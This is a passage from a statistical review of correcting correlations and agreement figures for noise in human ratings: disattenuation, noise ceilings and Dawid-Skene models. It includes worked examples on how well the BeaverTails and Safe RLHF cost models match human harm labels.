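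The choice of responses can also raise correlations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and language-model ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour. The samples came equally from the low, middle and high thirds of the automated scores, and according to the paper, this wider range raises agreement. A validation set that deliberately includes many very harmful responses will raise a cost model's correlation in the same way, and correcting for reliability can remove only part of the effect.

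### Why small samples break the correction

Researchers have to estimate reliability from a sample, and underestimating it distorts the corrected correlation more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true reliability in the example is 0.40, an estimate of 0.60 gives a corrected correlation of 0.58, while an estimate of 0.20 gives 1.01. Estimates near zero give impossible values far above 1.

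In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) studied two scores of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. One measures the network's error early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. Both scores change when the network is retrained, so Li and Ni trained it twice and averaged each score over the two runs. They then correlated the two scores within each of 100 classes, using roughly 500 images per class, and corrected each correlation for the estimated reliabilities of both scores. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest value was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and at least one was negative.

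An intraclass correlation is negative when the mean square within responses (MSW) is larger than the mean square between responses (MSB), which can happen by chance. If a single harm rating has a true reliability of 0.20 and three people rate each of 50 responses, the estimate falls below 0.10 about one time in seven. When it does, a raw correlation of 0.32 corrects to more than 1.

Li and Ni also proved that the standard correction has an infinite mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) when both reliability estimates are positive. The squared corrected value is proportional to 1/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is an estimated reliability. Near zero, ρ̂ is about ten times less likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 than between 0.01 and 0.1, but 1/ρ̂ is about ten times larger there. Each tenfold step towards zero therefore adds a similar amount to the average, so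 the average grows without limit. The proof doesn't require normally distributed errors, and it requires only one estimated reliability in the denominator, so it also applies when only the noise in the human ratings is corrected.

Estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate data doesn't help, because the denominator can still come close to zero. The chance of a near-zero estimate does fall exponentially with the number of responses, as long as the true reliability is above zero. The infinite average is therefore a concern for small studies with noisy ratings, but not for studies with thousands of responses and reliable ratings.

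A corrected value slightly above 1 can be harmless. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) compared fixed predictions with noisy recordings of neurons, which is mathematically close to comparing a fixed cost model with noisy ratings. They subtract estimates of the noise from the numerator and denominator of r², the squared correlation. In one simulation, the predictions were perfect and each of 362 stimuli had four recordings. The ordinary r² averaged 0.67 and the corrected r² averaged 1.00, with 90% of the corrected estimates between 0.93 and 1.07. About half exceeded 1, and lowering those to 1 would have made the average too low. A corrected value of 1.03 from a large study is consistent with a nearly perfect model, but a value of 24,000 means the data can't support a correction.

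### Testing before correcting

Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only when there is clear evidence that both measurements have some reliability. Their rule first checks whether each measurement's ratio MSB/MSW exceeds a cutoff from the F distribution, which describes how large the ratio gets by chance when responses don't differ. With their usual setting, a measurement with no reliability passes 10% of the time. If either measurement fails, the rule leaves the correlation uncorrected and marks it as such.

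If both pass, the rule divides by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities instead of the estimates. Each bound is 1 − (1 − ρ̂)/q, where q is another cutoff from an F distribution. Dividing by a larger number gives a smaller correction, so the rule tends to correct too little. If the corrected correlation still falls outside the range from −1 to 1, the rule sets it to the nearest limit.

For a fixed cost model, only the human ratings need the test. With 50 responses and three ratings each, the estimated reliability of the three-rater mean must exceed 0.26 to pass. With 500 responses, it must exceed 0.09. The earlier example has an estimated reliability of 0.67 and a raw correlation of 0.58, so it passes at both sample sizes. The upper bound on reliability is 0.76 with 50 responses and 0.70 with 500. Correcting with these bounds gives correlations of 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.71 when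 using the estimate.

Li and Ni tested the rule in simulations with three measurements of each unit, a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for both averages. The table shows the mean squared error of three methods, including the standard correction with estimates above 1 set to 1 and those below −1 set to −1.

| Simulation | Uncorrected | Standard, cut to ±1 | Test first | Left uncorrected by the test |
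|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 units | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 units, true correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 100 units | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 units | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With few units, the rule does little besides prevent a bad correction. It usually returns the raw correlation, so its error matches the raw correlation's. The raw correlation is itself far from the truth, with an expected value of only about 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in these simulations. A reader who overlooks the "uncorrected" mark could conclude that there is no agreement, when the study just can't measure it. With 500 units, the rule cuts the error by more than half.

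Li and Ni don't claim their rule is the best available. When the true correlation was 0.8, a method that sets a minimum reliability by simulation had an error of 0.29, against 0.42 for the rule. A good cost model may have a true correlation this high. The simulations are also harsher than the usual cost model check, because both measurements are noisy. If only the human ratings were noisy, with a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.4 would give a raw correlation of 0.4 × √0.2 = 0.18.

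The upper bounds assume normally distributed errors of equal size for every unit. Errors in harm ratings often differ in size, since raters may all give a plain refusal the lowest grade but disagree about a borderline answer. Li and Ni check for this by correlating each unit's variance with its mean. If the correlation is above 0.5 or below -0.5, they compute a second bound by resampling the units and use the larger of the two. In simulations with strongly unequal errors, bounds meant to cover the true reliability 90% of the time did so only 79% to 84% of the time. Resampling raised the lowest figure from 79% to 87%.

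They also applied the rule to all 50,000 images. To keep the errors independent, they took the two scores from different training runs and the reliabilities from two further runs. The rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. The standard correction, repeated over different assignments of the runs, gave values from 0.89 to 0.98, so the choice of method mattered much less with this much data.

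### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for a corrected correlation has to include the uncertainty in the reliability as well as in the raw correlation. The usual Hunter–Schmidt interval leaves out the first and treats reliability as known. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, derives a formula that includes both. For a correction on the human side only, it reduces to

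SE² = s_r²/ρ + r²·s_ρ²/(4ρ³)

where s_r and s_ρ are the standard errors of the raw correlation r and the reliability ρ. The cube in the second term makes uncertainty about a low reliability especially costly.

Suppose the correlation of 0.45 comes from 600 responses with one rating each, so s_r is about 0.033. The table shows 95% intervals for the corrected value of 0.71 under three assumptions about the reliability of 0.40.

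| Source of the reliability estimate | Standard error of reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as known | 0 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| 200 responses, three ratings each | 0.044 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 30 responses, three ratings each | 0.116 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

With a 30-response pilot, the data are consistent with both a mediocre cost model and an excellent one. Rating thousands more responses once each would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the pilot.

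Moss's formula assumes that the correlation and reliability come from independent samples. Simulations suggest that the interval is slightly too wide if they come from the same sample. Non-normal data are a more serious problem. In simulations with heavy-tailed data, a true correlation of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.60, Moss's 95% intervals contained the true value 87% to 92% of the time, and Hunter–Schmidt intervals 52% to 82% of the time. Moss advises checking that scores don't pile up in the lowest or highest category. Ratings of safety-trained policies often pile up this way, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

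Researchers who have the individual ratings can bootstrap the interval instead. They draw responses at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original sample, keeping each response's ratings and cost score together. They then recompute the correlation and the reliability, apply the correction, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Responses to the same prompt are likely to resemble one another, so if the sample contains several per prompt, it is safer to draw whole prompts with all their responses. If many draws have a reliability near zero, the interval will be unstable for the same reason as the correction itself.

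What to resample depends on the claim. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) compares automatic and human scores for summaries written by a set of systems. Resampling the input documents gives an interval for the same systems on new documents, resampling the systems gives one for new systems on the same documents, and resampling both gives one for new systems on new documents. Estimating an interval for how well a cost model will work on future policies therefore requires resampling policies, and a study with only three policies provides little evidence about a fourth.

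When a few people rate everything, another panel might also give a different correlation. Estimating this variation by drawing raters with replacement is risky, because a person drawn twice agrees perfectly with their own copy, which inflates the reliability. With three raters, one resampled panel in nine consists of the same person three times. Pospisil and Bair found a related problem when they resampled four repeated recordings of each stimulus. The intervals were too low and almost always missed the true value, because resampling uses noisy averages in place of the true values and then adds more noise. With a small panel, it is more informative to leave out one rater at a time and report how much the corrected correlation changes.

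A developer may also want to know whether rating noise alone could explain why the observed correlation is below 1. Lord (1956), in *A Statistical Test of the Hypothesis That a Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, derived an F test of the hypothesis that the true correlation is 1, for cases where only one variable contains error. Failing to reject this hypothesis is weak evidence that the cost model is perfect, because the test will rarely reject it when the study is small and the ratings are unreliable.

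### Ranks and yes/no verdicts

Spearman's formula applies to Pearson's correlation. It is only approximate for Spearman's rank correlation, because errors in ranks depend on the true ranks. For example, the most harmful response can't be ranked any higher, so any error moves it down. This hardly matters when scores and errors are normally distributed. In the running example, the rank correlation with single ratings would be 0.43 and the correlation between two raters' ranks 0.38, which gives a corrected value of 0.70, compared with a true rank correlation of 0.69. Ties are a bigger problem. If most responses are equally harmless, rating errors put them in an order that doesn't exist in T, and the approximation isn't guaranteed to be close in general.

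For safe/unsafe verdicts, the formula depends on what T means. If T is the share of a population that would call a response harmful, the formula holds exactly for Pearson's correlation. It also holds if T is itself 0 or 1 and raters have fixed error rates, provided that their errors are unrelated to the cost score once T is known. In that case

r(C, Y) = r(C, T) × (Se + Sp − 1) × √(π(1 − π)/(q(1 − q))) = r(C, T) × √κ

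where κ is Cohen's kappa between two interchangeable raters. With the kappas calculated earlier for raters who are right 90% of the time, a true correlation of 0.71 would appear as 0.57 when half the responses are harmful and as 0.36 when 5% are.

A correlation between continuous scores and a yes/no target usually can't reach 1. If the cost scores follow a bell curve and every harmful response scores higher than every safe one, the correlation is 0.80 when half the responses are harmful and 0.47 when 5% are, even with perfect labels. *Directional nature of the product–moment correlation coefficient and some consequences* describes a correction for this limit, which divides the observed correlation by the highest one possible for the same values, found by sorting both sets in the same order. The correction uses the labels as they are, so it doesn't correct for rating errors.

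T can also be a continuous severity that raters reduce to yes or no. The average verdict is then a nonlinear function of severity, and the usual correction gives a correlation that is somewhat too low. *A Comparison of Modern and Popular Approaches to Calculating Reliability* simulated two traits, each measured by ten yes/no items, with a true correlation of 0.70. Correcting with a common approximation for reliability gave an average correlation of about 0.65. Noise in the ratings doesn't generally shrink percent agreement or kappa between a cost model and a rater by a factor of √ρ1, so dividing either by √ρ1 isn't justified.

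## Noise ceilings computed from agreement between raters

A noise ceiling is the highest agreement with noisy ratings that a perfect predictor could reach. For Pearson's correlation, it is the square root of the ratings' reliability, the same number that disattenuation divides by. Percent agreement also has a ceiling, but the formula is different.

### Which correlation is the ceiling?

Researchers have used the word "ceiling" for several quantities. The table gives their values for a panel of three raters whose single ratings have a reliability of 0.40.

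| Comparison | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | ρ1 | 0.40 |
| One rater with the mean of k other raters | √(ρ1·ρk) | 0.52 |
| A perfect predictor with one rater | √ρ1 | 0.63 |
| A perfect predictor with the mean of k raters | √ρk | 0.82 |

The formulas follow from Spearman's derivation, treating a perfect predictor as noiseless. Only the two perfect-predictor rows are therefore ceilings. Which one applies depends on whether the cost model is compared with single ratings or with means. The gap between a typical rater and a perfect predictor widens as the panel grows. With a very large panel, one rater would correlate with the mean at only 0.63, while a perfect predictor's correlation would approach 1.

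Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both figures in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They asked 304 people how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person with phrases such as "a chiseled jawline", then compared the mean ratings with the answers of 16 language models. They correlated each rater's ratings with the mean of all the others' to represent a typical person, and used √ICC(1,k), which is √ρk, to represent an ideal model. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations clustered around the typical-person figure or above it.

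In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) use the agreement between one rater and the whole panel as an "upper bound" for language models. On ratings of machine-written recipes, GPT-4o correlated with the panel at 0.78, above the bound of 0.65. They note that their bounds are estimates that a model may exceed. But a good predictor should agree with the panel more closely than a typical rater does, so this result can be explained without sampling error.

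The bound can be far too low when the panel is large. About 70 people rated each of the 990 DICES conversations for safety. For these ratings, Bavaresco and colleagues give a bound of 0.27, measured as Cohen's kappa, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14. If alpha approximates the reliability of a single rating, one rater should correlate with the mean of the others at about 0.36, and a perfect predictor should correlate with the panel mean at about 0.96. Kappa and correlation aren't interchangeable, but a bound of 0.27 is clearly a poor guide to what a model could achieve.

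The same method can also give a bound that is too high, because the panel includes the rater being tested. That rater's errors appear in both the individual ratings and the panel's, which raises the correlation to √(ρ1/ρk), or 0.77 in the table's example. With three raters, this correlation exceeds the true ceiling when the reliability of a single rating is below 0.25.

### Beating human agreement

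In the running example, the cost model correlates more strongly with one person's ratings (0.45) than two people's ratings correlate with each other (0.40), even though the model's true correlation with harm is only 0.71.

If the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, this result shows that the model tracks T more closely than a single rater, whose ratings correlate with T at 0.63. But the mean of two people's ratings would do better still, since it would correlate with a third person's ratings at 0.48. A cost model trained on many people's labels can gain the same advantage by learning what their judgements have in common rather than their individual errors.

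This kind of comparison also cannot show that a model judges better than people in general. If T is the average human verdict, no predictor can be more accurate than T. If T is the correct reading of a written rule, a model that noticed harms most raters miss would agree with them less. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites simulations by Richie and colleagues in which agreement between annotators was not an upper bound on a model's performance.

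Comparing a model's correlation with mean ratings to the correlation between two individual raters exaggerates the model's advantage. The example cost model correlates at 0.58 with the mean of three raters, while two individual raters correlate at 0.40. The equivalent human figure is the correlation between one rater and the mean of three others, which is 0.52.

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they compare neural networks with brains. They can measure a network against the noise ceiling, estimated from repeated recordings of the same individual, or against the similarity between two individuals' brains, which is typically lower. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both. On some standard vision datasets, networks already reach about 90% of the similarity between one animal and another. A comparable report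 for the example cost model would give its correlation with single ratings (0.45), the correlation between raters (0.40) and the noise ceiling (0.63).

### When noise varies between responses

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling that allows for noisier ratings on some responses than on others, and for unequal numbers of ratings.

The derivation defines the perfect predictor as the expected mean rating of each item. The variance of the observed means is the variance of these expected values plus the average noise variance of a mean. The covariance between the observed means and the perfect predictor equals the predictor's own variance, so

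ceiling = √(1 − N/V)

where V is the variance of the observed means and N is the average of s²/m over all items. For each item, s² is the variance of its ratings and m is their number.

In the earlier table of four responses with three ratings each, the means are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so V is 6.67. The values of s² are 3, 9, 3 and 4, and dividing each by 3 and averaging gives N = 1.58. The ceiling is √(1 − 1.58/6.67) = 0.87. The one-way intraclass correlation for three-rater means is (20 − 4.75)/20 = 0.76, and its square root is also 0.87. The two methods always match when every response has the same number of ratings, even if the noise varies between responses, because both use only the average noise.

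A ceiling calculated from the average error variance and the average number of ratings can differ from the one given by Cumlin's formula when some responses have more ratings than others. Suppose half the responses are plain refusals with an error variance of 0.5 and ten ratings each, and the other half are borderline answers with an error variance of 3.5 and two ratings each. If the true variance is 2, the calculation from averages gives a ceiling of 0.93. Cumlin's formula gives 0.83, which is lower because the responses with the noisiest ratings also have the fewest.

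Cumlin tested the formula using the fact that the squared ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent panels' mean ratings. For each of four datasets, Cumlin repeatedly split the raters into two halves and used only one half to predict the correlation between the halves' mean ratings. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings with between 5 and 583 ratings per film, the predicted correlation was 0.72 and the actual one was 0.73, while a standard intraclass correlation gave 0.90. The prediction was less accurate for a set of synthetic speech clips, where the predicted correlation was 0.27 and the actual one was 0.30. This test can't detect errors that all the raters in a dataset share, since both halves contain them.

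Cumlin also applied the ceiling to DNSMOS Pro, a network that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. The last column divides the network's correlation by the ceiling.

| Recordings | Correlation | Ceiling | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass-filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

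Noisier ratings explain part of the drop on recordings with bursty distortions. If the corrected correlation had stayed at 0.92, the raw one would have fallen only to 0.64. The rest of the drop, to 0.39, could come from larger errors by the network or from a narrower range of true quality, just as responses from a safety-trained policy can have a narrower range of true harm.

Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with three ratings each. That may be too few for harm ratings with low reliability, because the ceiling depends on the same variance estimates as disattenuation and so becomes unstable too.

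### The ceiling for yes/no labels

The rate at which two raters agree on safe/unsafe verdicts sets limits on how often a perfect predictor could match a new rater. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen rater calls a particular response harmful, and let d = |2p − 1| be the majority's margin, which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous.

Two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. The best any predictor can do is give the majority verdict, which matches a new rater with probability (1 + d)/2. Averaging over responses gives

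A = (1 + mean of d²)/2

ceiling = (1 + mean of d)/2

where A is the pairwise agreement rate. Since d lies between 0 and 1, its mean is at least as large as the mean of d², which is 2A − 1. The ceiling is therefore at least A. The mean of d also can't exceed the square root of the mean of d², because a variance can't be negative. Together these facts give

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

If two raters agree on 82% of responses, the ceiling is between 82% and 90%. It is 90% if raters split nine to one on every response, as they would if each made random mistakes 10% of the time. It is 82% if raters are unanimous on 64% of responses and evenly divided on the rest. Harm ratings probably fall between these extremes, because some responses are plainly safe and others are contentious. Collecting four or more votes per response can narrow the range by showing how much disagreement varies across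 responses.

The same formula works for choices between two responses, with p as the chance that a rater picks a particular response as more harmful. It doesn't apply to a majority vote, which is less noisy than a single verdict. If each rater is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect predictor would match the majority that often.

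Estimating each response's p from its votes, instead of using the bounds, makes the ceiling look too high when panels are small. Suppose three people vote on a response that divides raters evenly. They all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority's average share is 75%, although no predictor could match a new rater more than 50% of the time. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias.

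Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error rate on GoEmotions, a set of texts with about 3.4 emotion labels each. For seven classes of emotion, the estimates ranged from 20% to 39%, depending on the estimator. A public classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, so it appeared to have either a lot of room to improve or none. After allowing for the different estimators and for annotation noise, Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

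### Ceilings for BeaverTails and Safe RLHF

In the larger BeaverTails release, Ji and colleagues found that raters agreed on 81.68% of safety verdicts and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. These figures imply a ceiling between 81.7% and 89.8% for verdicts and between 60.9% and 73.4% for comparisons. Their cost model matched 95.62% of verdicts and 74.37% of comparisons, both above the highest possible ceiling.

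Dai and colleagues report 66.53% agreement on safety for the Safe RLHF data. This figure probably describes comparisons between responses rather than verdicts on single responses, because they contrast it with 61.65% for a single overall preference. The corresponding ceiling is between 66.5% and 78.7%, and the ranking accuracy of their first cost model, 74.47%, is within that range.

If every rater is equally likely to make a mistake on every comparison, and the cost model's mistakes are independent of the raters', its accuracy against the true order is

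½ + (observed accuracy − ½)/√(2A − 1)

After correcting for rater noise, the first Safe RLHF cost model's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.2447/0.575 = 0.93. Under the same assumptions, a single rater would be right on 79% of comparisons.

The two papers seem to describe the same cost model. They give identical figures for its safety accuracy and for the accuracy of the accompanying reward model, and their ranking accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. Yet replacing the 66.53% agreement rate with BeaverTails' 60.91% raises the corrected accuracy from 93% to an impossible 102%. The table repeats the calculation for all the Safe RLHF cost models. The corrected columns are calculated from the published numbers and assume that each agreement rate applies to every model's test data.

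| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Corrected, A = 66.53% | Corrected, A = 60.91% | Safety accuracy | Corrected, A = 81.68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 93% | 102% | 95.62% | 107% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 95% | 106% | 84.54% | 93% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 92% | 102% | 85.88% | 95% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 86% | 94% | 85.83% | 95% |

### Why a cost model can score above its ceiling

If the test labels come from new raters judging the same kinds of responses under the same procedure, no predictor can score above the true ceiling except by chance. Inoshita therefore treats a score above the estimated ceiling as a sign of a problem, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The estimate may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the score and the ceiling may come from different evaluation procedures.

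Chance could account for the ranking result. Ji and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of the smaller BeaverTails release and tested on the rest, which would be about 3,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons, the ranking accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and it exceeds 73.4% by only 1.0 point. The safety accuracy is 5.8 points above its ceiling, more than 15 times its standard error, so it needs another explanation.

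The raters may have been more consistent on the test data. The agreement rates come from the larger release of 333,963 labels, while the cost model's scores come from the smaller one. To make a safety accuracy of 95.62% possible, raters would have to agree on at least 91.6% of verdicts in the smaller release, or about 95% if the cost model were right 98% of the time. Nobody can check this from the published labels, because only one person rated each response in the smaller release. The share of unsafe responses was similar in the two releases, at 57% in the smaller and 55% in the larger, which gives no reason to expect such a large difference in agreement.

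The contractor's quality team reviewed every label before passing the batch to the researchers, which may have made the final labels more consistent than the raters' first answers. If raters were wrong on 10.2% of verdicts, as the upper ceiling implies, reviewers would have had to correct at least 57% of the mistakes to make the cost model's score possible. Review can explain the score only if the published agreement rate describes the labels before review.

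The researchers' checks suggest that many of the reviewed labels were still wrong. Over two months, the researchers' agreement with these labels rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. If the researchers were always right and 10% of the test labels were wrong, a cost model that differed from only 4.4% of the labels must have reproduced more than half of the wrong ones. But the researchers may have made mistakes too, in which case the labels were better than these checks suggest.

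A cost model could reproduce wrong labels if it had already seen them. Ji and colleagues don't say whether they split the data into training and test sets by prompt, response or comparison. Splitting by prompt would keep all the responses to a prompt in one set, while splitting by response would put some in each. The model could then learn about the prompt in training, but this could raise its score above the ceiling only if it could also learn from the labels how a particular rater judged that prompt, for example because one person had labelled all its responses.

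Splitting the data randomly by comparison would cause a more serious leak. The smaller release has 30,144 comparisons among 30,207 responses, so each response appears in two comparisons on average. If one of them were in the test set, the other would have a 90% chance of being in the training set, with the same safety verdict for that response. The cost model could then score well by memorizing verdicts. The results of some test comparisons would also leak, because if *a* was rated more harmful than *b* and *b* more harmful than *c* in the training set, the order of *a* and *c* would follow.

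The later Safe RLHF rounds count somewhat against this explanation. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt and compared every pair, so splitting the data by comparison should have leaked verdicts in every round. Yet safety accuracy fell to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third, both below the BeaverTails ceiling. This evidence is weak because they also added new adversarial prompts and a penalty on large cost scores, which may have made memorization less likely.

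The rule that raters must rank every safe response as less harmful than every unsafe one lowers the ceiling. Raters who see the same safety verdicts have to agree on every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so their disagreements are concentrated in the other pairs. If 20% of pairs are mixed in this way, the overall agreement of 60.91% means that raters agree on only 51% of the other pairs, and the highest possible ceiling falls from 73.4% to 66.0%. By itself, the rule makes the cost model's ranking accuracy harder to explain.

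But the raters may not have seen the same verdicts. If they had, and agreed on at least half of the pairs that weren't mixed, an agreement rate of 60.91% would mean that at most 22% of pairs were mixed. Pairing responses at random would make about 49% of pairs mixed, although responses to the same prompt are probably similar and so produce fewer. If the raters saw different verdicts, the rule sometimes forced them to rank a pair in opposite orders. The smaller release has only one verdict per response, so the agreement rate that applies to it would not include this kind of disagreement, and its ceiling could be higher.

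The rule may also make the cost model look better than it is. If 40% of test pairs were mixed and the model ordered 95% of them correctly, an overall accuracy of 74.37% would mean it ordered only 61% of the others correctly. The model could separate safe from unsafe responses well but be much worse at judging which of two unsafe responses was more harmful. Reporting ranking accuracy separately for mixed and unmixed pairs would show any such gap.

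Mistakes common to the whole pool of raters can't explain a score above the ceiling, because they raise the ceiling too. But they undermine the corrected accuracy of 93%, because the formula counts as correct any mistake the cost model has learned from its raters.

New labels could show which explanation is right for the safety verdicts. If two new people rated each of the roughly 3,000 test responses, their agreement rate would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 82% from 92%. Comparing the cost model with these new verdicts would also test for leakage, since they couldn't have been in its training data.

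## Dawid–Skene and other models that infer the true label

Corrections for attenuation and noise ceilings each adjust one overall figure, whereas latent-class models use a record of who gave which label to estimate how often each rater errs and how likely each response is to be harmful. The best-known of these models comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knows the patients' true answers.

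### From votes to a probability of harm

The model assumes every response has an unobserved true class, either harmful or safe. A share π of responses is harmful. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table giving the chance of each label for each true class. With two classes, the matrix has only two free numbers, the rater's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning raters' errors are unrelated once the true class is fixed.

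If π and the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability that response i is harmful:

p_i = h_i / (h_i + s_i)

Here h_i is π multiplied by Se for each "harmful" vote and by (1 − Se) for each "safe" vote. The term s_i is (1 − π) multiplied by (1 − Sp) for each "harmful" vote and by Sp for each "safe" vote.

Suppose 10% of responses are harmful. Rater A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, while two other raters each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. If only A calls a response harmful, then

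h = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144

s = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0073

and p = 0.0144/0.0217 = 0.66. The response is probably harmful, although two of the three raters called it safe. A wrongly flags only one safe response in 100, whereas the others miss 40% of harmful ones, so their "safe" votes are weak evidence. If the other two vote "harmful" and A votes "safe", the probability is 0.29, which again goes against the majority.

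With this panel, the more likely class always matches A's vote. Labels chosen this way are wrong for 1.9% of responses, compared with 3.1% for majority votes. But the probabilities depend on prevalence as well as the raters. If only 2% of responses were harmful, as might happen after safety training, a "harmful" vote from A alone would give a response a 0.27 probability of being harmful.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that the formula automatically discounts careless raters. If a rater votes "safe" 90% of the time, whatever the response contains, their vote multiplies h and s by the same factor and so doesn't change p. A rater who is consistently wrong is as informative as one who is consistently right, provided that most of the panel is accurate enough to reveal the pattern of errors.

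### Estimating the error rates

In practice, nobody knows π or the error rates. They would be easy to estimate if the true classes were known, and vice versa, so Dawid and Skene use expectation–maximization (EM) to alternate between inferring the classes and estimating π and the error rates.

1. Start with a rough p_i for each response, such as the share of its raters who voted "harmful".
2. Estimate the prevalence and error rates, counting each response as partly harmful and partly safe. With y_ij equal to 1 if rater j called response i harmful and 0 otherwise,

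   π = mean of p_i

   Se_j = Σ p_i·y_ij / Σ p_i

   Sp_j = Σ (1 − p_i)(1 − y_ij) / Σ (1 − p_i)

   where the sums cover the responses that rater j labelled.
3. Recalculate every p_i with Bayes' rule, and repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

With more than two classes, each response i has a probability p_ik for every class k. The chance that rater j gives label l to a response of class k is the sum of p_ik over the responses j gave label l, divided by the sum of p_ik over all responses j labelled.

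A round of EM never makes the observed votes less probable under the model. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of EM's solutions is hard to characterize in general, so it is sensible to run EM from several starting points.

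Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted the two-class model to three radiologists' independent readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The radiologists looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The table compares the results with those from treating the majority verdict as correct.

| | Majority verdict | Latent-class model | Standard error of the model's estimate |
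|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men with thickening | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.3 points |
| Cases missed by reader 1 | 15% | 24% | 11 points |
| Cases missed by reader 2 | 25% | 36% | 17 points |
| Cases missed by reader 3 | 16% | 25% | 12 points |

One round of EM, starting from the majority figures, raises the estimate of reader 1's miss rate from 15% to 17%, and further rounds raise it to 24%. If the model is right, the majority figures are too low because a majority verdict leaves out every case that at least two readers missed. By the model's estimates, about 92 men had thickening, and about 17 of them had at most one positive reading.

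### Why two raters are too few

With two raters, the model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. The votes provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible vote combinations add up to 100%. Different values of the unknowns can therefore fit the votes equally well.

Suppose 20% of responses are harmful and two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Each rater flags 26% of responses, and both flag 17%. These figures would be almost the same if 30% of responses were harmful and each rater had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95. The share flagged by both would differ by only 0.05 percentage points, and slightly different error rates would remove that difference, so rating more responses would not help to tell such cases apart. A third rater of the same quality would help, since all three would flag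 14.7% of responses in the first case and 12.7% in the second.

Three raters provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. To see how these numbers determine the answer, let J_j = Se_j + Sp_j − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Under conditional independence, the covariance between raters 1 and 2 is

cov(1, 2) = π(1 − π)·J_1·J_2

and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Next, subtract each rater's flag rate from their votes, multiply the three results for each response, and average the products. This average equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)·J_1·J_2·J_3. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes the J terms and leaves

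(1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π))

which depends only on the prevalence. It is 1.5 when 20% of responses are harmful and 0.87 when 30% are. Once π is known, the covariances give each J, and the flag rates give each sensitivity and specificity.

The calculation fails if any rater is guessing. Three raters also provide no spare data for checking the model's assumptions. Four raters provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which is enough to test the fit. However, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found that such tests missed correlated errors in roughly a quarter to a third of simulated datasets, in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*.

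Researchers who have only two raters need other information. They can assume that one rater's error rates are known. Walter and Irwig warn that treating a fallible rater as perfect makes the other one look worse, and the same applies to a cost model checked against a single annotator. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines labels from two language models, using 400 human labels to set the starting values and a prior that favours accurate raters. With so few raters, these choices largely determine which of the possible solutions EM returns.

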